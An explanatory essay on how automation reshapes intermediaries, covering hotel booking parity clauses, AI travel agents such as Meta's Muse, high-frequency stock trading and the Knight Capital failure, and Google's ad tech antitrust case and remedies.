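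Orbitz also built a direct connection to airlines' internal systems, which let them avoid some of the reservation fees they had complained about for years. Orbitz said the connection could save an airline about $12 of the usual $16 in fees on a ticket. By 2003 four airlines were using it for over 70% of their Orbitz bookings. Here too, the new software handled the easy bookings first, while trips that combined several airlines were too complex and still had to go through the older system.

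Partner airlines paid Orbitz lower fees and in exchange had to give it any fare they published on their own or anyone else's website. This requirement works much like a parity clause, which forbids a seller from offering a lower price through other channels. Travel agents objected that the arrangement kept the best fares from them. The Transportation Department found in 2002 that Orbitz was not anticompetitive, though the Justice Department was still investigating a year later. Orbitz's owners were airlines, so unlike the owners of an independent booking site, they had no wish to raise what airlines paid.

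### How a parity clause raises the commission

Hotels are in a weaker position than JetBlue because a traveller who needs a room in an unfamiliar city has usually never heard of most of the hotels there. A site that lists them all is useful. Suppose using the site is worth $5 to each guest, the site charges a 15% commission, and competition among hotels pushes prices down until each hotel keeps $85 a night after any commission.

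Without a parity clause, the hotel charges $85 on its own website and $100 on the booking site, because it receives $85 either way after the site's 15% commission. Guests find the hotel on the booking site but book on the hotel's website, because it costs $15 less and the booking site's convenience is worth only $5 to them. To get any bookings, the site would have to cut its commission to about 5.6%, so that the hotel could charge $90 there, only $5 more than on its own website, and still receive $85.

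A booking site may add a parity clause to its contract with a hotel. The clause requires the hotel to charge the same price everywhere, so guests can't get a lower price by leaving the site.

| | No clause, 15% commission | Clause, 15% commission | Clause, 20% commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price on the hotel's website | $85 | $100 | $106.25 |
| Price on the booking site | $100 | $100 | $106.25 |
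| Where guests book | Hotel's website | Booking site | Booking site |
| The site's income per night | $0 | $15 | $21.25 |
| What the hotel keeps | $85 | $85 | $85 |

When the site raises its commission from 15% to 20%, the hotel has to raise its price on both websites. Guests pay $6.25 more on either one, so they don't switch to booking directly. Even after allowing for the $5 of convenience, they are $16.25 worse off than if they had booked directly without the clause. The economists Benjamin Edelman and Julian Wright modelled this kind of arrangement in 2015 and called it price coherence.

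A hotel could refuse the clause and leave the site, but it would lose the guests who look nowhere else, and nearby hotels that stayed would pick them up. So each hotel may sign even if they would all be better off had none signed. The commission still has a limit, because at some price people stay at home or hotels decide that the site's guests aren't worth the commission.

If the first site's clause covers other booking sites as well as the hotel's own website, it can stop a rival from competing through lower commissions. If a rival charges 10%, the hotel could offer the room there for $94.44 and still keep $85. But the clause would require the hotel to charge $94.44 on the first site too, where it would keep only about $75.50. The hotel will probably not lower its price, so the rival has no lower price to show guests and may as well raise its commission and spend the money on loyalty points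 or advertising. A narrower clause, which covers only the hotel's own website, makes it easier for a rival with lower commissions to compete because the hotel can charge less there than on the first site.

The reservation systems had already worked in much the same way. A passenger paid the same fare whichever system the agent used, booking fees rose, and the systems' owners spent heavily to win over the agencies that chose which system to use. Several European countries later banned parity clauses for hotels, so a hotel there can legally charge less on its own website, but guests still have to notice the lower price. An AI agent that checked the hotel's website every time would notice it more often than people do.

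Booking sites spend part of their commission on attracting travellers. Booking buys a third of its traffic from Google and spends more than $5 billion a year on marketing, according to an independent stock analyst who writes as Mostly Borrowed Ideas. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 reported the analyst's remarks in *体验了Muse后，我清仓了Airbnb* ("After trying Muse, I sold all my Airbnb shares", 2026). These are one investor's round numbers, but they suggest that part of the savings from automation went to Google. Taking a booking costs the company very little, but it has to pay Google to bring travellers to its website. In the gatekeeper model, the booking site is a gatekeeper to hotels and also a customer of a bigger gatekeeper, Google.

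### AI agents that book trips

By the start of 2026, Booking.com and Expedia had apps in ChatGPT, so a person who asked it for a hotel got answers from the booking sites. The hotel group Accor launched its own app in January. According to The Hotel Blueprint's *AI and Hotel Distribution in 2026* (2026), the app shows rates and rooms but sends guests to Accor's platform to book, so that Accor keeps the payment and the customer's data. Hyatt launched a similar app and reported that search on its rebuilt website now led to more bookings and longer stays, but gave no figures.

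In March OpenAI decided to leave checkout to merchants. Shares in Expedia and Booking rose sharply, Skift reported, since an assistant without checkout has to send customers to another company to book. In August Google added hotel booking to AI Mode, its conversational search. Its partners included Expedia, Booking.com and hotel chains such as Hilton and Marriott, according to Travolution's *Meta launches Muse, a general‑purpose personal AI agent set to impact travel*.

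Meta launched Muse in September for users in the United States. Muse can book, buy and negotiate, and it keeps working while the app is closed. For many flights it uses Duffel, a British company with connections to airlines' booking systems. According to PhocusWire, Duffel issues the ticket as the travel agency and supports the customer afterwards, with human staff for problems the software can't solve. Duffel's chief executive said that companies like Meta want to offer travel without becoming online travel agencies themselves.

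| What the traveller uses | Who handles the booking | Does it avoid the booking sites? |
|---|---|---|
| Accor's app in ChatGPT | Accor | Yes |
| Muse, flight through Duffel | Duffel, as the travel agency | Yes, but with another agency in their place |
| Muse, flight on an airline's website | The airline | Yes |
| Muse, hotel from Expedia | Expedia | No |

Expedia announced the arrangement in the last row on September 22, and it went live in November. According to trade press reports, Expedia remains the merchant of record, the company that charges the customer's card and handles refunds. Its shares still closed down 7.7% on September 23, while Airbnb's fell 7.6% and Booking's 5.1%, according to The Hotel Blueprint's *Expedia Stock Fall on Muse* (2026). Moadel (2026), in *Travel Booking Stocks Tumble as Muse Threatens to Bypass Them*, gave similar figures that afternoon. Expedia fell the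 most even though it was the only one of the three that had a deal with Muse.

Investors seem to have been thinking about later versions. StockStory's *Expedia (EXPE) Stock Trades Down, Here Is Why* (2026) relays a Bloomberg Intelligence scenario in which existing travel, ride-hailing and delivery companies could lose more than $5 billion in revenue if agents took 5% to 10% of their business. The analyst who sold his Airbnb shares had asked Muse to find him places to stay within two hours' drive of home. He liked a farmhouse, and within a minute Muse told him that he could book it directly for 60% less than on Airbnb. That is one search by one person, and a normal commission would not explain a difference that large. But parity clauses exist to prevent this kind of comparison, and few people on holiday bother to make it.

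The podcast host who interviewed the analyst objected that people pay Airbnb because they don't trust strangers on the internet and want someone to refund them when a place turns out badly. The analyst replied that an agent could judge trustworthiness by reading reviews from all over the web. This answers only part of the objection, because reviews help guests avoid bad hosts but don't get them a refund. Duffel's support staff and Expedia's role as merchant suggest that Meta, too, prefers to have another company handle refunds.

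Travellers have so far shown little sign of changing their habits. Expedia's chief executive, Ariane Gorin, said in November that AI agents had yet to alter customers' booking decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Expedia CEO Says AI Agents Have Yet to Change Booking Habits* (2026). Gorin has an interest in saying so, but Skift, which does not, also found that people use AI models to discover trips but seldom arrive at the booking sites ready to pay. Citrini Research's fictional memo described booking sites collapsing by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, that scenario looks wrong, at least on timing.

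The price of being booked by an AI agent is still unclear. The Hotel Blueprint notes that Expedia's announcement does not establish whether hotels pay their usual commission on a room sold through Muse, Meta's AI agent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that Meta has promised to keep conversations with Muse away from its advertising business. If Meta keeps that promise, it gives up one source of revenue from the service, but it could still charge the business that gets the booking.

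Booking has prepared for either outcome. Its chief executive, Glenn Fogel, told a conference in June that customers want "a travel agent in the pocket" (Fortune, 2026). In September Booking.com introduced Lola, an agent that can book concerts and restaurants as well as trips (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*). The company has also invested in a separate AI travel venture, as has Airbnb. Busch (2026), in *The right to not have missed*, warns that hotels could end up paying the same parent company for a place both on the booking site and in the assistant's answers.

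If travellers start their searches with another company's assistant, Booking may suffer less than Airbnb. About 90% of Airbnb's visitors come to it without paid advertising, by the same analyst's estimate, so it would have to start paying for customers it now gets free. Booking already pays Google for a third of its traffic. It might pay Meta or OpenAI instead, and the analyst thinks it could get a better price.

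## Stock trading: how software replaced human dealers

Travel agents lost the easy bookings to software but kept many of the complicated ones. On stock exchanges, software took over most of the intermediary's job, largely because it could quote better prices than human dealers. Much of this software follows rules written by programmers and is far simpler than today's AI agents. But it has traded for decades without a person approving each deal, and most of its counterparties are now other programs.

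### What a market maker is paid for

Someone who wants to sell 500 shares at 10:15 will rarely find a person who wants to buy exactly 500 shares at that moment. A market maker is a dealer that buys the shares and, unlike a broker, owns them until it finds a buyer. It posts a bid, the price at which it will buy, and a slightly higher ask, the price at which it will sell. The difference is the bid-ask spread.

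*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) measured how much of the spread market makers kept and how much they lost when prices moved against them, using 943 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) between 2001 and 2005. It compared the price of each trade with the midpoint between bid and ask at the time of the trade and five minutes later. If the midpoint has risen five minutes after a market maker sells, the market maker sold too cheaply, probably to someone who knew more. The table gives averages for the largest fifth of companies, whose shares cost $45.90 on average. A basis point is a hundredth of a percent.

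| | Basis points | Cents per share |
|---|---|---|
| What the investor pays beyond the midpoint | 3.67 | 1.68 |
| What the market maker loses as the price moves | 2.71 | 1.24 |
| What the market maker keeps | 0.96 | 0.44 |

Nearly three quarters of the charge covered losses to better-informed traders, a form of the adverse selection that used-car buyers face. The remaining 0.44 cents had to cover wages, equipment and the risk of holding shares. A newcomer could therefore undercut an established dealer by spending less on staff, but it could gain much more by avoiding trades with better-informed traders.

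### The 2003 experiment with automatic quotes

The NYSE assigned each stock to a specialist, a dealer on the trading floor who oversaw all the orders in it. The specialist knew about orders and prices before people elsewhere did. In return, the specialist's obligations included trading when buyers or sellers were missing, letting customers' orders go first, and otherwise trading for the firm's own account only as far as an orderly market required.

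Specialists also had to publish the best available bid and ask. At the start of 2003 their clerks typed these in by hand and could barely keep up. The exchange then introduced software that updated the quote whenever an order changed the best bid or ask. It switched six heavily traded stocks to the software on January 29, more than 200 others over the next two months, and the rest on May 27.

The stocks switched to automatic quotes at different times, so Hendershott and colleagues could compare stocks that had switched with stocks that had not on the same days. A rise in the whole market would have affected both groups. The researchers could not see which orders came from programs, so they used the number of electronic messages as a proxy. In the most active stocks, messages rose by about 50%, more than people at keyboards could plausibly have produced.

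For the largest companies, the gap between the midpoint and the quoted price shrank by 0.50 basis points, and the amount investors actually paid beyond the midpoint fell by 0.17 basis points. The second reduction would save an investor about $23 on a purchase of 30,000 shares at $45.90. Hendershott and colleagues found no reliable effect of algorithmic trading in smaller companies, possibly because most of those stocks switched on the same day, leaving little to compare.

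Investors did not receive all of the savings. Market makers lost much less to informed traders, probably because programs could withdraw an outdated price before anyone traded on it. But the part of the spread that market makers kept rose. The specialists' share of trading in large stocks fell, which suggests that other firms were collecting the extra revenue. Hendershott and colleagues had expected competition to reduce this revenue, and suggested that good trading programs took so long to build that the first firms to use them had few competitors.

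The study that Hendershott and colleagues published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2011 covers a calm period when share prices were mostly rising. They warned that electronic market makers might switch off in a falling market. In the crash of 1987, some human market makers on Nasdaq had similarly stopped answering their phones.

### How the specialists lost their role

After 2003, specialists still executed most trades by hand, and the NYSE still handled about 80% of the trading in the stocks it listed. A 2005 rule change helped end both. Until then, other markets had to respect a better price on the NYSE floor, even though a person took several seconds to act on it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, removed that protection for manual quotes. The NYSE began offering fully automated access to its quotes in October 2006. The SEC's *Concept Release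 on Equity Market Structure* (2010) shows how quickly trading in NYSE-listed stocks changed.

| | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of trading | 79.1% | 25.1% |
| Time the NYSE took to fill a small order | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Trades per day, all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

The New York Stock Exchange abolished the specialist's post in 2008. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2008) explains that information once confined to the floor was now available everywhere. The "designated market makers" who replaced specialists lost the early look at incoming orders but could trade much more freely for their own accounts. They had to match the best price in the country for only 5% of the day in busy stocks and 10% in quieter ones. Exchanges kept some people on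 the floor for openings, closings and unusually large trades, where the NYSE thought human judgement still mattered.

Most of the new electronic firms had no such duties. Many exchanges paid them a rebate for each share that traded against their posted prices, and charged whoever accepted the price up to 0.3 cents a share. The spread was therefore no longer a market maker's only income.

### The race to be first

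US exchanges generally did not allow quotes in fractions of a cent, so once the spread in a popular stock had fallen to one cent, a market maker could not offer a better price but could still be faster. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Cramton, Budish and Shim argued that the exchanges' rule of processing orders one at a time, in order of arrival, makes speed too valuable.

Suppose five equally fast firms trade a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. One is offering to sell at $100.00 when S&P 500 futures jump in Chicago, and everyone can see that the fund is now worth $100.05. The seller tries to cancel its offer while the other four try to buy. The seller's message has a one-in-five chance of arriving first. Otherwise the seller loses five cents a share, so its average loss is four cents a share each time this happens. It has to recover that loss from ordinary investors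 through a wider spread, even though nobody had private information.

A firm that gets slightly faster than the others can win every time, whether it is buying or cancelling. If all five firms pay for the same improvement, each is back to one chance in five, with higher costs. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions a $300 million private project from 2010, a fibre-optic cable between Chicago and the New York area that cut about three milliseconds from the round trip. Traders have since moved to microwave links.

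Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured how much these races matter. Ordinary market data do not record failed orders, so researchers can see who won a race but not whether anyone else tried. Two of the three worked for Britain's financial regulator, and they obtained every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. The data contained 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

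A typical large company's stock had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by five to ten millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth lost money, but races made up 22% of trading volume in the hundred largest companies. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. Their results suggest that about $5 billion a year is at stake in stock markets worldwide, if other exchanges resemble London's.

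Three firms won about 55% of the races and six firms won 82%. The same six took about 80% of the shares traded in races but had posted the prices for only 42% of them, so much of the money went from slower firms to faster ones. This resembles an extreme form of the escalating fixed costs that Sutton described. A program that is almost as good as the best one gets nothing in a race, whereas in most lines of business it can still find customers.

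Aquilina and colleagues say that investors still pay less to trade than they did when people set the prices, but that most of the savings came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. The race continued after that.

Cramton and colleagues proposed collecting orders for, say, a tenth of a second and filling them together at a single price. Arriving a microsecond earlier would no longer help, so firms would have to compete on price. Aldridge (2026) objects in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that prices would react to news more slowly. She cites Taiwan, which replaced frequent auctions with continuous trading in 2020. Prices became more accurate and trading easier in small and medium-sized stocks, although fast traders captured more of the gains and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. But Taiwan had held its auctions every five seconds, fifty times the interval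 that Cramton and colleagues suggested, so its experience is weak evidence about a much shorter delay.

### Free trades and payment for order flow

Most individual investors never take part in these races directly. They place orders through a retail broker, usually in an app, and most large American brokers have charged no commission on ordinary share trades since 2019. Robinhood had offered free trading for several years when Charles Schwab cut its $4.95 commission to zero in October of that year. TD Ameritrade and E*Trade followed within days.

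Brokers also earn money from customers' cash and loans, and many sell their customers' orders to wholesalers, which are market makers that fill retail orders themselves instead of sending them to an exchange. The fee a wholesaler pays the broker is called payment for order flow. These orders are valuable because people buying a few shares on their phones rarely know something the market doesn't. In the figures from 2001 to 2005, a dealer kept only 0.44 of the 1.68 cents because it lost the rest to informed traders. A dealer that serves only uninformed customers can keep much more, or share it.

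The wholesaler can share the money with the broker, or with the customer by filling the order at a better price than the exchanges show. The broker negotiates the split out of the customer's view. According to the SEC's 2020 case against Robinhood, large brokers typically took 20% of the shared money and left 80% to their customers. Robinhood agreed to roughly the reverse. The SEC calculated that worse prices cost Robinhood's customers $34.1 million more than they saved in commissions. Robinhood paid $65 million to settle without admitting or denying the findings.

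Wholesalers can give one broker's customers better prices than another's for the same trade, and payment for order flow does not always explain the difference. The economist Christopher Schwarz and his colleagues placed about 85,000 matched orders through several brokers and found that the cost of buying and then selling ranged from 0.07% to 0.46% of the amount traded. The differences in payment for order flow were too small to account for this range, and a customer with only one account would have no way of noticing it.

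Here too, a few firms have most of the business. The SEC found in 2022 that six wholesalers received more than 90% of individual investors' orders to trade at the current price. Two of them, Citadel Securities and Virtu, handled about two thirds of the shares that wholesalers traded. If those two were the same size, they alone would add about 2,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The SEC proposed making wholesalers compete in auctions for individual investors' orders, but withdrew the plan in 2025.

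Wholesalers may also make trading more expensive for everyone else. When they take the uninformed orders, a larger share of the orders reaching the exchanges comes from informed traders, and market makers there need a wider spread to protect themselves. Wholesalers reply that their customers get better prices than the exchanges display. This is generally true, but the displayed prices might be better if retail orders went to the exchanges too.

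### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

One afternoon in May 2010, when investors were nervous, a US fund manager decided to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell about 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. According to Benefits Canada, such a rule assumes that high volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, so a seller who stays at a small percentage of it should not push the price down much.

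That afternoon, high-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly tried to resell them, often to each other. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute and the program sells 900. If trading firms then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 20,000, the program will sell 1,800 in the next minute, even though nobody new wants to own them. In one 14-second stretch, according to the joint investigation by the SEC and the futures regulator, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

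The futures exchange's safety system then halted trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. The trouble had already spread to individual shares. Many market makers' programs had paused because prices were moving too fast, and some wholesalers stopped filling retail orders themselves and sent them to the exchanges. With few real offers left, some orders were filled at placeholder quotes that market makers had never expected anyone to accept. A few shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points during the day and regained most of that within minutes.

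According to Aldridge's summary of later research, high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not start it. Each program, including those that switched off, was doing roughly what its owner wanted. Regulators responded with automatic pauses for individual stocks and a ban on placeholder quotes. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below pre-crash levels. Reversing house sales or completed freight deliveries would be much harder.

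### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, then one of the largest wholesalers in the United States, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012 because of a mistake in updating its software. The SEC described the mistake in an order the following year.

Knight used a program to break customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. The program still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code this function used to detect when an order was complete, and did not test whether the function still worked. In 2012 its programmers wrote new code for an NYSE service for retail orders and reused the signal that had once switched on the old function. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the company's eight servers.

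When the market opened, the eighth server received orders with that signal and started the old function. The function kept sending out small orders because it did not detect when a customer's order was complete. It turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff didn't know the cause and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those run the old function too.

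Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the company had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. By the end, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It survived the week by raising $400 million from investors. A competitor took over the company the next year, and its business later became part of Virtu.

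A human dealer could also have made a terrible trade that morning, but could not have made four million of them. When a program costs almost nothing per transaction, it can repeat an error until something stops it.

### Making a registered broker answer for the software

By 2010, some trading firms were using a broker's name to send orders straight to exchanges, bypassing all of the broker's checks. In January of that year, the SEC proposed ending this practice, and in November it adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. Only brokers that belong to an exchange, or subscribe to a similar trading system, can give anyone access to it. The rule makes them responsible for every order placed through them, whether it comes from their own program or a customer's.

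The broker must set credit and capital limits in advance, and its systems must block orders that would exceed them or whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker, not the customer whose program is trading, must generally control these checks. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. In 2013 Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule. The penalty was small compared with Knight's trading loss, which had already given every other broker a strong reason to check its own systems. Although the rule did not make Knight careful, it established in advance which company was responsible for the orders.

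Much of this depends on features that few other markets have. An exchange can turn away anyone who isn't a member, and its members have licences and capital to lose. A share order is also easy to check, because a computer can multiply the price by the number of shares and compare the result with a limit. The same check could stop an AI agent from paying a million dollars for a truckload of plastic pots, but it would not reveal that the trucking company had a poor safety record.

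Freight brokers at least have to register and post $75,000 of security, though that would cover little of the loss from a failure like Knight's. On the open web, an AI agent can fill in a shop's order form much as a person would, with no member firm between them. A marketplace or payment company could take on that role by admitting only agents whose operators had registered and put up money, but this would also give it the power to decide whose agents could trade.

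## Advertising exchanges: automated brokers with hidden fees

The market for advertising on websites works much like the automated stock market. When someone opens a news article, software offers the empty spaces on the page for sale, other programs bid for them, and the winning ad appears within a fraction of a second. Nobody approves the individual deals, and handling one more costs almost nothing. Audits have nevertheless found that between a third and a half of the money advertisers spend never reaches the website. The largest intermediary, Google, acted for both buyers and sellers while owning the busiest exchange.

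### One advertising slot, from page load to payment

A newspaper's website uses an ad server, software that decides what goes into each space on a page. When a reader opens an article, the ad server checks whether an advertiser has already bought the space directly from the newspaper. If not, it offers the space to one or more exchanges. Each exchange describes the space, the page and often the reader to buying tools, which bid for advertisers. A large advertiser usually has an advertising agency and a sophisticated buying tool, while a local plumber might use Google Ads, formerly AdWords.

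The buying tool works out which of its customers would value this reader most and sends a bid. The exchange picks the highest bid, subtracts its fee and reports the rest to the ad server, which compares it with offers from elsewhere. The reader sees the winner's ad. Weeks later, the money moves from the advertiser to the buying tool, then to the exchange and then to the newspaper. The buying tool and the exchange each take a share before passing on the rest.

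Google has charged two fees on ads bought through Google Ads and sold through its exchange, AdX. Google Ads has kept about 14% of the advertiser's spending on average, and AdX has charged 20%.

| Step | Fee | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| The advertiser pays | | $1.00 |
| Google Ads, the buying tool | 14 cents | 86 cents |
| AdX, the exchange | 17 cents | 69 cents |
| The newspaper receives | | 69 cents |

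Google published a similar figure in 2020, saying that publishers kept over 69% of the money if both sides used its tools. The calculation leaves out the ad server's small fee. At $2 per thousand ads, the dollar pays for 500, so AdX earns about a thirtieth of a cent on each. A fee that small is easy to overlook, and neither the plumber nor the newspaper sees the whole chain.

### What the audits found

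ISBA, which represents British advertisers, hired the accounting firm PwC to trace where advertisers' money went. The first study, published in 2020, covered 15 large advertisers and 12 publishers. PwC collected data on 267 million ads but could trace only 31 million (12%) all the way from advertiser to publisher. For those ads, each pound of spending was divided as follows.

| Who received it | Pence |
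|---|---|
| Publisher | 51 |
| Advertising agency | 7 |
| Buying tool | 8 |
| Data and other technology for the buyer | 10 |
| Exchange | 8 |
| Other technology for the seller | 1 |
| Nobody could tell | 15 |

PwC suggested several explanations for the missing 15 pence, including fees that did not show up in the data, currency conversion and intermediaries reselling the space to one another, so it was not necessarily fraud. But even with auditors asking on their behalf, well-known advertisers buying from well-known publishers could not account for almost a third of their intermediary costs, and a small advertiser would have had little chance of tracing its own.

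In the second study, published in January 2023, publishers received 65% of the money and the untraced part fell to 3%. Some of the change came from better records, which let PwC match a much larger share of the ads. The remaining costs still made up about a third of the money.

A 2023 study by the Association of National Advertisers, the American counterpart of ISBA, followed $123 million that 21 advertisers had spent on 35.5 billion ads. It measured how much of the money paid for ads that a real person could have seen on a reasonable website. Out of each dollar entering a buying tool, 29 cents went on transaction costs and 35 cents on ads that were worth little or nothing, which left 36 cents. In the association's follow-up in late 2024, that figure was 43.9 cents. These figures are not comparable with PwC's, which include money that publishers receive for ads no reader sees, such as those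 at the bottom of a page that no one scrolls to.

About 15% of the spending in the American study went to websites that exist mainly to show ads. The average campaign ran on 44,000 websites, far more than any employee could check. An exchange that takes a percentage earns as much from a dollar spent on a worthless site as from a dollar spent on a newspaper, so it has little incentive to reject the site. Cheap matching let advertisers buy from many more sites, but no one had enough reason to vouch for those sites.

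### How Google came to stand on every side

Google started on the advertisers' side of the market with AdWords, a service launched in 2000 that sold ads next to search results and attracted huge numbers of small businesses. In 2008 Google completed its $3.1 billion purchase of DoubleClick, which had the leading ad server for publishers and a new exchange, AdX. The ad server was later called DFP, and about 90% of the market eventually used it. Google also let its AdWords customers buy space on other companies' websites, and sent most of their bids to AdX.

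Google acted as an agent for both sellers and buyers of advertising, and it also owned the exchange where they traded. These roles conflict because a seller's agent is supposed to get a high price, a buyer's agent is supposed to get a low one, and an exchange's owner wants as many deals as possible to go through its own exchange. A Google manager raised the problem in an internal email that the US government later used in court. The manager compared the arrangement to what would happen "if Goldman or Citibank owned the NYSE".

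The conflict is easiest to see from the buyer's side. A newspaper might want at least 80 cents for a group of ads and offer them both on AdX and on an exchange that charges 10%. The advertiser would have to bid $1.00 on AdX but only about 89 cents on the other exchange. A buying tool that worked only for the advertiser would choose the cheaper exchange, but if Google Ads did so, Google would lose its 20-cent exchange fee. Sending the bid to AdX to keep that fee is steering, even though the customer doesn't know there was a choice.

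### The practices the court found unlawful

The US government and a group of states sued Google in 2023. On April 17, 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in eastern Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publishers' ad servers and for ad exchanges on the open web. She also found that Google had unlawfully tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX, since a publisher could get real-time bids from AdX only by using DFP. She rejected a third claim, about advertisers' buying networks, and did not find that buying DoubleClick was anticompetitive.

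Search Engine Roundtable lists four practices that the court found Google used to protect its monopoly. The prices below illustrate how the practices worked, and all are per thousand ads.

First Look let AdX buy a space before any other exchange could. DFP used a rival exchange's past average to estimate what it would pay. If that average was $2, a bidder on AdX could get the space for slightly more than $2, even if someone on the rival exchange would have paid $5 to reach that reader.

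Publishers got around this in the mid-2010s with header bidding, which used code on their pages to request live bids from several exchanges before contacting DFP. DFP then passed the best of those bids to AdX as the price to beat, which gave Google a different advantage, called Last Look. If the best rival bid was $3, AdX's customer could win with $3.01. Rivals also faced a version of the adverse selection that stock dealers face, since they tended to win only the spaces that Google's bidders had declined at a known price.

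Dynamic Revenue Share let AdX change its fee from one ad to the next. If a publisher wanted at least $2 and AdX's best bid was $2.40, the normal 20% fee would leave the publisher with $1.92, and it would refuse. AdX could make the sale by cutting its fee to just under 17%. It could recover the difference by charging more than 20% where there was little competition, and its average fee stayed the same. Although discounts usually help customers, AdX could limit its discounts to sales where they were needed, partly because it could see what rivals had offered.

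Some publishers had responded by setting a higher minimum price on AdX than on other exchanges, to give those exchanges a chance. Google banned this in 2019 with its Unified Pricing Rules. A publisher could no longer accept $2 from another exchange while demanding $3 from AdX. The rules worked much like a hotel booking site's parity clause, because sellers could no longer offer a lower price through a cheaper intermediary.

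### Why cheap software did not bring the fee down

Running an auction is not difficult, and much of the software is free. Prebid, the most widely used header bidding program, is open source. A Google manager wrote in 2018 that he did not think there was "20% of value in comparing two bids". Under Bertrand's model, a competitor should have offered to compare them for 10%, then another for 5%, until the fee was close to zero.

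Competitors charged less, but publishers care about how much they receive, not what percentage they pay in fees. Suppose the best bid is $1.00 on AdX but 80 cents on a rival exchange, because Google's advertisers don't bid there.

| Exchange | Best bid | Fee | Publisher receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdX | $1.00 | 20% | 80 cents |
| Rival | 80 cents | 10% | 72 cents |
| Rival that works for nothing | 80 cents | 0% | 80 cents |

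Even a rival exchange that charged nothing would only match Google's offer to publishers, so it would have to pay them to win their business. Google's fee was therefore a price for access to its advertisers more than a price for matching, and the cost of matching had little influence on it. A rival could not reproduce Google's base of millions of advertisers, who had signed up to appear in search results, even though it could copy the auction software in a few weeks.

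A publisher could not easily punish Google by switching ad servers either, because it would lose AdX's live bids. A rival exchange could reach DFP's publishers through a Google service called Open Bidding, but it had to pay Google a fee of about 5%. Advertisers had no reason to complain about AdX's fee, because it came out of the publisher's side of the deal.

Google's defence was that publishers have many options and choose its tools because they are simple, affordable and effective. This has some merit, since a single company can connect the steps more smoothly and a small business gets access to thousands of websites without hiring anyone. Google also competes for advertisers' money with Meta and Amazon, which sell space on their own services. But if quality alone explained the 20% fee, Google would have had less need to tie AdX to its ad server or to forbid publishers from favouring other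 exchanges.

### The remedies and the appeals

The government wanted to separate the businesses. In a brief filed before the remedies trial, the Department of Justice (2025) identified common control of DFP, AdX and AdWords as the root of the problem. A company that kept all three would still have the motive to favour itself, whatever rules it had to follow.

Judge Brinkema's order of September 2, 2026 rejected the sale of AdX, the publication of the code for DFP's final auction, and a possible later sale of the rest of the ad server, according to PPC Land, an advertising news site. Digiday reports that she had questioned throughout the trial whether a breakup could work. There was no obvious buyer without competition problems of its own, and Google would probably have delayed a sale for years by appealing. She also pointed out that nobody could say what the market would look like in three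 to five years. The government has now failed in all three of its attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

Instead, Google has to open its tools to competitors. The Department of Justice (2026) says that AdX must send live bids to other companies' ad servers, and that both AdX and DFP must work with Prebid. Google also agreed not to bid in a discriminatory way through AdWords and to disclose more about how its auctions work. The live-bid requirement directly addresses the tie between AdX and DFP, because a publisher could leave DFP and still get bids from Google's advertisers. It helps rival exchanges less, because they need those advertisers to bid in their own auctions.

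On October 2, the government and Google submitted a joint draft of the final judgment, with rival wordings in brackets where they still disagreed. The government wanted Google to open its ad exchange within six months. Google wanted twelve, and under its wording publishers outside the United States could wait up to 24 (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*). The two sides also disagreed about access to data and the powers of the court's monitor. The judge had not signed the document when Rijo wrote about it on October 6. In her written opinion, the judge expected the changes to take up to 15 months.

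The judgment would cover only ads on ordinary web pages. Search ads, social media, mobile apps and most video fall outside it, so it would leave much of the online advertising market as it is.

Both sides may appeal. The government said it might challenge the refusal to order a breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. By late October, publishers in a separate New York case were arguing that Google's own appeal should not delay their trial, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. The judge in that case had already barred Google from disputing the Virginia findings again, but the publishers still have to prove that the practices harmed them and by how much. Any damages could matter more to Google than the new rules.

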